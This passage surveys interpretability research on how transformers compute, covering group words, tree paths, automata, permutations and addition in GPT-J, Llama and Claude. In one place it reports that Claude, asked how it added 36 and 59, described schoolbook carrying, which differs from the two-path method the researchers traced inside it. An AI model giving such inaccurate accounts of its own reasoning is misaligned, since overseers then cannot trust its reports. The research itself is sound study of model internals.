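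The experiments establish that the carry reaches the right place, but not that any particular head picks out the column that determines it, so this step is still unexplained even in the best-tested networks.

### Words in an infinite group

The group Ã2 consists of symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. Reflections in the three sides of one triangle, written here as 1, 2 and 3, generate the group. Doing a reflection twice has no effect, and alternating any two for three reflections in total gives the same result whichever comes first, so 121 equals 212. Because the group is infinite, no table can list all its products, and a network has to work with words, which are sequences of reflections that represent elements.

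Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, trained one-layer transformers to predict an element's left or right descent set. The left descent set contains the letters that can begin a shortest word for the element, and the right descent set contains the letters that can end one. For 121, both sets are {1, 2}, because 212 is an equally short word for the same element. In the main experiments, every input was in normal form, meaning it was the first in dictionary order among the shortest words for its element.

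The networks trained on 30% of the 1,998 normal forms of up to 36 letters and had to give an answer after every letter. Over four runs, test accuracy averaged 100% for left descents and 99.96% for right descents. The networks had to generalise less than these figures suggest, because many words begin with the same letters. In the main run for left descents, only 2% of the beginnings of test words had not appeared in training. Accuracy on the new beginnings was 100%, both in that run and in another where 16% were new.

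For right descents, the last position attended mainly to positions an even number of steps away. This led Grigsby and colleagues to a proposition about the group, which they then proved. In a shortest word of at least two letters, the right descent set always contains the last letter. The only other letter it can contain is the second-to-last, and it does exactly when two equal letters stand two places apart, both an even number of steps from the end. In 12132, the two 1s meet this condition, so 3 should also be a possible last letter. Replacing 121 with 212 gives 21232, and then replacing 232 with 323 gives 21323, which ends in 3.

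For left descents, 44% to 51% of the last position's attention went to the first six letters, where an even spread would have put 17%. Grigsby and colleagues then proved that the first six letters of a normal form determine the left descent set. The cases in their proof imply that five are enough. The words 23121 and 23123 show that four are too few, because they share their first four letters but have different left descent sets. The first can be rewritten as 32312 and so has the set {2, 3}, while the second can't be rewritten and has only {2}.

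They also trained networks with some letters hidden. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when only the first five letters were visible, but test accuracy fell below 70% when those five were hidden. These were newly trained networks, so the results show where the information is in the words but not how the original network used it.

The proofs don't depend on what the networks compute. Grigsby and colleagues suspect that experts already know both results. Grigsby and colleagues didn't extract a circuit or test whether the networks detect repeated letters. Mathematicians have known since 1993 of a finite automaton that processes words in such groups, and the team suggests looking for it in the networks' weights.

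Accuracy depends heavily on how the words are chosen. With random ten-letter words, test errors became common from about the fifth letter. When the only restriction was that no letter appeared twice in a row, they became common from about the eighth. For both kinds of words, a network has to compute how far the word can be shortened. The main experiments used words already in normal form, which made this step unnecessary.

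## What do small transformers learn for tasks with several steps?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. One layer of neurons is enough to add two numbers. But a person composing a hundred permutations or tracing a route through a family tree works one step at a time, which can take more steps than the transformer has layers. The transformer must then either learn a method with fewer steps or write intermediate results into its output, where it can read them again.

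### Finding a path by starting at the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers, each with one attention head, to find paths in trees. Each tree had 16 numbered nodes, and no node had more than two children. The input listed the tree's edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then the goal, then the root. The goal was always a leaf, a node without children. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 random trees with shuffled edge lists, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

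The hard part is choosing between two children, because only one of them leads to the goal. Going up is easier, since every node has just one parent. The network therefore starts at the goal and climbs, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. Take a tree in which A is the root and F is the goal:

DF, EG, BD, CE, AB, AC | F : A

The network finds the first step from A as follows:

| Layer | What the attention head does | Node reached |
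|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, and the goal to the final position | F |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in F | D |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in D | B |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in B | A |

The chain has reached the current node, A, so the next step is B, the node just below A. The network outputs B and repeats the search with B as the current node.

Brinkmann and colleagues first looked for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. After layer 1, a probe at a child's position identified the whole edge with an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum, compared with 0.11 before that layer. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

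Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account with causal scrubbing. If it is right, the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, and nothing else about the tree affects its output. Replacing that output with the head's output on another tree that has the same node three edges above the goal should then leave the network's performance unchanged. For paths of up to five edges, such replacements preserved close to 100% of performance, where 0% is uniform guessing. They tested each head separately, so small errors could still add up if all the heads were scrubbed together, as happened in the bracket classifier.

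### Paths longer than the network is deep

The five heads after layer 1 can climb at most five edges. One of Brinkmann and colleagues' example trees has a path of nine edges: 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11. Five steps up from the goal, 11, lead only to 15. The root's other child, 7, also has descendants, so reaching 15 doesn't determine whether the network should output 1 or 7.

The network gets further by running several chains at once. It uses input positions that hold nothing the task requires, such as those of the commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. In layer 1, each register receives a starting node, and later layers move up the tree from there. The registers come before the goal in the input, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Each register usually starts from the same node in every tree, unless that node is a leaf or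 appears later in the list.

In the last two layers, the final position can join its own chain to chains from the registers. In the example, the final position has climbed from 11 to 6 by the end of layer 4. By then, a register that started at 6 would have reached 13, and one that started at 13 would have reached the root. Together, the three chains cover all nine edges.

To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' contents after layer 4 with contents from other trees. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that. The account predicts that the network should start to need the registers at that point, although the network did not depend on them entirely.

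The model also uses a rule of thumb, in which the heads in the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. A leaf other than the goal is a dead end, so the rule picks the correct child when the wrong one is a leaf. It doesn't help at node 9, where both children have descendants. In these trees, long paths tend to have few forks, so the rule often works where climbing doesn't reach far enough.

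For paths of more than five edges, the last two heads no longer behaved as the climbing account predicts, and scrubbing them made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the experiment without scrubbing what these heads read from the registers and the children's positions, the network kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This test is lenient because it leaves intact the parts of the computation that the account describes least exactly. The analysis also covers only one network and only edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.

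A network needs fewer layers if it can write out the steps of its search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that solve the same kind of task by writing the path from the goal up to the root, then writing it in reverse.

### Shortcuts through a long sequence

Joining separately computed chains takes fewer layers than climbing one edge at a time. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a similar idea works for every finite automaton. An automaton has a finite number of states, and its current state and input determine its next state. A light switch, for example, has two states and the inputs "toggle" and "do nothing".

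The obvious method is to update the state after each input, which takes as many steps as there are inputs. The alternative is to treat each input as a function that maps every possible state to the next one. Two neighbouring functions can be combined without knowing the current state. For example, flipping a light switch twice leaves the light as it was, whether it started on or off. One layer can combine neighbouring pairs, the next can combine those results into groups of four, and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Liu and colleagues call a method a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length, and they focus on shortcuts that don't need enormously wide layers.

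A transformer can simulate some automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For the light switch, an attention head can spread its attention evenly to measure the share of toggles, and the neurons can then compute whether the number of toggles is even or odd. Permutations of three objects take two rounds of counting. Each permutation is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, sometimes followed by one fixed swap. A swap reverses the effect of all later rotations. The network can therefore count the swaps before each position, add the rotations that follow an even number of swaps, subtract the others, and take the remainder modulo 3.

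Liu and colleagues prove that methods like this exist for all "solvable" automata, which can be decomposed into modular counters and simple memory units. S5 can't be decomposed this way, and if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can compose S5 sequences of every length.

These theorems show what a transformer's weights can represent, but not what it learns in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every automaton, including S5, although training was unstable. Groups in which the order of operations matters needed deeper networks.

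They did not establish which shortcuts these networks use, though they inspected some attention patterns. One task follows a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end. The walker's position depends only on the last wall touched and the steps since then, so a network can find the last wall touch and count from there. In a trained network, some attention heads attended to moments when the walker was at a wall. This is consistent with that method, but attention patterns alone are weak evidence, as Wen and colleagues later showed with bracket strings.

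On the light-switch task, the transformers trained on sequences in which about half the inputs were toggles, and their accuracy fell when the number of toggles was unusual. A network that counts the toggles and then decides whether the count is even would be expected to make these errors, because it has to learn the answer for each count, and a random training sequence contains 70 or more toggles only about once in 25,000 times. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no such errors. The transformers also failed on sequences longer than those in training. Training them to write out each state, with attention biased towards recent positions, solved both problems, but they then needed one step per input again.

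### Two ways to track a permutation

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested whether trained networks combine neighbouring steps. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, two families of small language models, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. Some models had already been trained on ordinary text, while others started from random weights. After each permutation, the model had to output the product of all the permutations so far.

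If a network combines neighbours, each position holds the product of the last two elements after one layer, the last four after two layers and the last eight after three. With eight elements, the first element therefore affects the final answer through positions 2, 4 and 8 in turn. A network that worked step by step would instead pass the first element's effect through positions 2, 3, 4 and so on, one position per layer.

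Li and colleagues used activation patching to trace this route. They changed the first permutation, ran the network, and then restored the original activations in one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. The number of positions they have to restore to recover the original answer should double with each layer if the network combines neighbours, and grow by one per layer if it works step by step.

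The results matched neither the step-by-step method nor one that does all the work in a fixed number of layers. They formed two clusters. In the first, the restored part had to grow exponentially, as expected if the network combines neighbours. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. In the second, the early layers work out whether the whole product is even or odd, which only requires counting the odd permutations. This leaves 60 of the 120 permutations in S5 as candidates, and the network finds the right one by combining neighbours. Several tests separate the two:

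| Test | Associative | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring part of the sequence in the middle layers | Brings back the whole answer if the part is long enough | Can bring back the answer except for its parity |
| Reading parity with a linear probe | Fails, or works only in the last layer | Works from the early layers on |
| Attention heads that favour odd permutations | None found | At least two, in early layers |
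| Longer and longer sequences | Parity and full answer fail at the same length | Parity stays accurate for longer |
| Order of learning | Parity and full answer together | Parity first |

The patching result is the most informative because it depends on which permutation Li and colleagues changed. When the altered sequence had the same parity as the original, both kinds of network responded the same way. When the parity differed, only the parity-first networks showed the pattern of a correct answer with the wrong parity. The two algorithms predict different outcomes here, whereas the GCR and coset accounts predict the same outcomes for most of the interventions on S5.

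However, Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary, but not sufficient, for a network to use the algorithm. The tests show which elements a layer has combined, but not how it combines two of them. Chughtai and colleagues explained that step differently from Stander and colleagues.

The parity-first networks show hints of cosets. With three objects, the activations for the six possible products form three pairs, each with one even and one odd permutation. These pairs are cosets, but that means little, because all six ways of pairing even with odd permutations give the left or right cosets of some two-element subgroup. A network trained on S5 provides a slightly better hint. In three dimensions, its activations form four clusters that depend on the place of object 1, with two of the five places sharing a cluster. The permutations that send an object to the same place form a coset,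 but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these clusters.

The order of the training data alone could decide which algorithm a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had trained on text and the parity-first one if they had not. Model size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also steer a model to the parity-first algorithm by first training it to predict parity, even if it was a Pythia model that had trained on text.

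Networks with the associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences, but both kinds failed abruptly at some length, typically close to the training length. Lack of depth can't explain this, because the Pythia model used in most of the experiments has 12 layers, which would be enough for 4,096 elements if the group size doubled in each layer.

### What depth saves

A network with one hidden layer has to combine all the elements at once. Marchetti and colleagues calculated in February 2026 how many neurons this takes. To compose k elements, such a network has to multiply k numbers, one from each element. Two neurons that square their pre-activations are enough to multiply two numbers, but multiplying three takes four neurons that cube theirs:

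(x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³ = 24xyz

Each additional number doubles how many such powers are needed, and a known theorem shows that an exact product of k numbers needs at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ of them. Marchetti and colleagues show that (k + 1) · 2ᵏ⁻¹ · ⌊n/2⌋ neurons are enough to add k numbers modulo n, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. In 2,205 training runs on modular addition, the width that networks needed for a near-perfect fit grew in line with this formula. Narrower networks often did well but were not exact.

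Deeper networks can avoid the exponential growth because the operation is associative. To compose eight elements, the first layer combines four pairs, the second combines the results into two products, and the third combines those two. Each combination needs only the neurons of a two-element network, which is 336 for addition modulo 113. A recurrent network can even use the same 336 neurons for every combination, but has to make the combinations one after another:

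| Elements | Neurons with one hidden layer | Layers when combining in pairs | Total neurons when combining in pairs | Steps in a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 336 | 1 | 336 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,240 | 2 | 1,008 | 3 |
| 8 | 64,512 | 3 | 2,352 | 7 |

Marchetti and colleagues wrote down weights for both kinds of deep network but did not prove that training finds them. When they trained recurrent networks to add pairs of remainders, the networks learned one irrep at a time, and the matrix that carries information from step to step mostly kept the irreps separate, as in the handwritten version. Li and colleagues' transformers are the best evidence here that layered networks can learn the tree through training.

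### Which irreps come first

For networks with one hidden layer, Marchetti and colleagues also derived the order in which training picks up the irreps. Of the irreps that the network has not yet learned, the next is the one with the highest value of

sᵏ⁺¹ / (C · d)^((k−1)/2)

Here d is the irrep's dimension, C is 1 for irreps with real matrices and 2 for the others, and s measures how strongly the irrep is present in the vectors that encode the group elements. With one-hot vectors, s is 1 for every irrep, so low-dimensional irreps come first. For S5, whose irreps are all real, the values are:

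| Dimension of the irrep | 2 elements | 4 elements | 8 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.0078 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.089 | 0.0036 |
| 6 | 0.408 | 0.068 | 0.0019 |

With two elements, a four-dimensional irrep's value is only 12% higher than a five-dimensional one's, but with eight it is more than twice as high. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the small gap with two elements is why Chughtai and colleagues, who composed only two, found no strict order after the sign irrep. Marchetti and colleagues see their own result as support for a form of strong universality, in which networks learn irreps in order of dimension.

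The derivation doesn't fully cover those S5 networks, however. It assumes polynomial activations, tiny starting weights and training on every possible sequence. It also assumes that neurons keep their irrep while the loss falls, which Marchetti and colleagues support mainly with experiments. Finally, it requires every irrep to have a different value. One-hot vectors give the standard and sign-standard irreps of S5 the same value, so the rule can't explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard irrep so much more often.

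## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, without seeing an operation table. If circuits in small networks are a guide to those in larger ones, the resemblance should be easiest to find in addition. Researchers studying models with billions of weights found that the models encode numbers as waves and contain neurons that each respond to one period. They disagree about whether these neurons together carry out an algorithm.

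### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. These models treat each such number as a single token, the unit of text they read and write, so they produce the whole answer at once.

In all three models, nine functions of a number approximate its activations well: the number itself, and a cosine and sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalised helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on one sum and patched in activations for the first number of another sum. The real activations raised the logit of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. The helix approximation raised it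 by up to 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by up to 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

They propose that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that into logits. For 36 + 59, waves of equal strength would give these scores:

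| Distance from the right answer, 95 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Sum | 4 | 1.12 | 1.49 | −0.05 | 3.81 |

The short periods easily rule out 94 and 96, but 85 and 105 come close to the right answer. As this would predict, most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by 10, with 45.7% being 10 too low and 27.9% being 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether forgotten carries could explain the low answers, but sums that need a carry were not significantly more common among those errors.

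GPT-J relies mostly on a small part of its network to add. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 neuron layers had 95% of the effect of patching all 28. With only 1% of the neurons intact and the rest fixed at their averages, the model got 80% of the sums right. Replacing the intact neurons' pre-activations with fitted waves and straight lines kept about three quarters of this performance.

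However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons produce the helix for a + b, which is the step that would make the algorithm a clock. They only conjecture that the neurons use the addition formulas from trigonometry. The finished helix doesn't show that the model uses a clock, because small networks with pizza-like neurons can also have clock-like logits. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama less well than the other two models.

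### A collection of narrow rules

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the neuron layers kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to keep performance high.

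Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can name. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, several of these neurons each add a little to the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the overlap exceeded 60%.

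Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29% on the problems that type should affect, and by less on other problems. Deleting neurons from several rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number from rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 neurons per layer from applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero. The rules also developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. In grokking, by contrast, a circuit replaces memorised answers.

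These deletions show that the neurons matter for the problems their labels describe, but they don't rule out that the neurons carry out an algorithm together. The neurons in an S5 network also follow narrow rules, yet 25 of those neurons can solve the task exactly, because their weights fit together. Nikankin and colleagues sorted their neurons by type but did not determine whether the neurons' weights fit together in this way.

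### Adding 36 and 59 along two paths

Researchers traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, in 2025. They first trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers. Its 30 million units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons because few of them are active at once. They then calculated which features influenced which others on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Two paths run side by side:

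| Path | What it reads from the inputs | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Something near 36, something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6, a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path estimates the size of the whole sum, which already includes the carry, so the model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the last column, unlike the small transformers that add digit by digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model generated an explanation of the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

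The last-digit path needs an intermediate feature for "6 plus 9" because of a limit that also applies to neurons in small networks. Before the nonlinearity, a feature's value is the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. Suppose a feature is meant to detect every pair that adds up to 5. Its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the feature would also respond to a pair with a different sum.

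To test the two paths, the researchers reversed the activity of the feature for "ends in 6". This suppressed the last-digit path, left the rough path mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. If the model was adding the remaining digit to itself, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. The experiment is better evidence that the paths are separate than it is for any explanation of what the model does when one input is missing.

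The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text with no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, it helps the model predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998.

These results reflect both the model and its substitute, which reproduced the neuron layers' outputs with a normalised error of about 22%. The analysis also took the attention patterns as given. The interventions on the real model are therefore better evidence than the graph of influences.

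### What month is six months after August?

Language models place the months on a circle, much as a small network places the numbers it adds. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not add modulo 12 directly, as the circle might suggest.

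The researchers searched the activations at the last position for the directions that carry the month, the offset and the answer, and tested them with interchange interventions. The inputs were cleanly separable just before the neurons of layer 18, and the answer appeared just after. At that point, patching in activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to questions about other months. Patching activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Patches of this second kind gave the expected number in over 60% of cases. The answer 114 is consistent with the model encoding numbers as waves, because every period it uses divides 100, so each wave has the same value at 14 and 114.

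The patches even separated 9 from 21, although both mean September. If the model had been adding modulo 12, the two would have been identical. For questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of the patches still produced the correct sum.

Just 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, account for most of the addition in layer 18. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron contributes a vector in its own direction on a circle, and these vectors add up to one that points to the sum. This closely resembles the small networks, in which the outputs of neurons with a shared frequency and different phases add up to the coordinates of a + b.

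Unlike a ReLU neuron, each of Llama's neurons computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the result by the other. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one sum to read the first input and the other to read the offset, so they can form products directly. In ordinary addition, all 28 mix the inputs in both sums. Feucht and colleagues therefore explain part of what Kantamneni and Tegmark left unexplained, but they don't derive the answer from the weights as Yip and colleagues did for modular addition.

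The periods are less arbitrary than the key frequencies in addition modulo 113, because decimal notation gives 2, 5 and 10 a special role. Feucht and colleagues cite several studies that found such periods in language models, including *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which is about how different models learn similar number representations.

### One mechanism or several?

These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 counts as a heuristic for Nikankin and colleagues, as part of a wave with period 10 for Kantamneni and Tegmark, and as part of the last-digit path in the account of Claude. The accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. Feucht and colleagues examined the layer where Llama forms the sum, whereas Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons from the whole second half of the network, which includes later layers that turn the sum into an answer.

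Some of the conflict remains. A wave of period 100 that peaks between 150 and 180 must also peak between 50 and 80, so it can't explain a neuron that responds only to the higher range. Claude likewise has features for sums that begin with a particular digit, which don't fit the helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, and the evidence favours that view. But the 28 neurons show that waves account for a large share of the computation in at least one model. That model dates from 2024 and was among the three in the 2025 study, so the retest doesn't show how current models add.

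### What makes a language model harder to explain

In a small network, the task is known exactly and the weights are used for nothing else. Researchers can list all two-digit sums, but not all the texts in which a language model has to add, and they don't know how often each kind occurred in training. This affects even routine ablations. Nikankin and colleagues replaced components' activations with their averages over arithmetic problems, which preserved whatever those problems have in common. A circuit can therefore pass their test without including the parts that recognise a sum.

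When several tasks share a component, it is harder to say what the component is for. The same neurons add numbers, months and hours, though about 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation matter only for that operation. A label that fits a neuron on 10,000 sums may be wrong for other inputs.

No theorem supplies the right basis for a language model, as the irreps do for a group. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a prominent wave of period 2 when they analysed 360 numbers, but it disappeared when they added one more, although interventions showed that GPT-J does use that wave. The helix also did worse than a generic approximation with the same number of dimensions on three of the five other tasks they tried, including division. Another danger is that the step that computes the answer may not use a structure that is really there, as happens with the circle of months.

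### Training a model to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems by changing the model. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

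They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss on each task below a target. They held all activations outside the circuit at their averages over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

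The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (such as neurons and attention channels) and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value, whose sign determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections in total, so a researcher could inspect all of them.

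A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the deletions because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

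For a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions of text worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For their explanations by hand, they chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

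To explain existing models, researchers have trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two at every layer. They trained it to keep the dense model's outputs nearly the same when translated activations replaced the originals. They call their results preliminary. Even if the two models matched closely, they might still take different steps within a layer.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined Gao and colleagues' coding model one weight at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that holds for one task may not cover everything the weight does.
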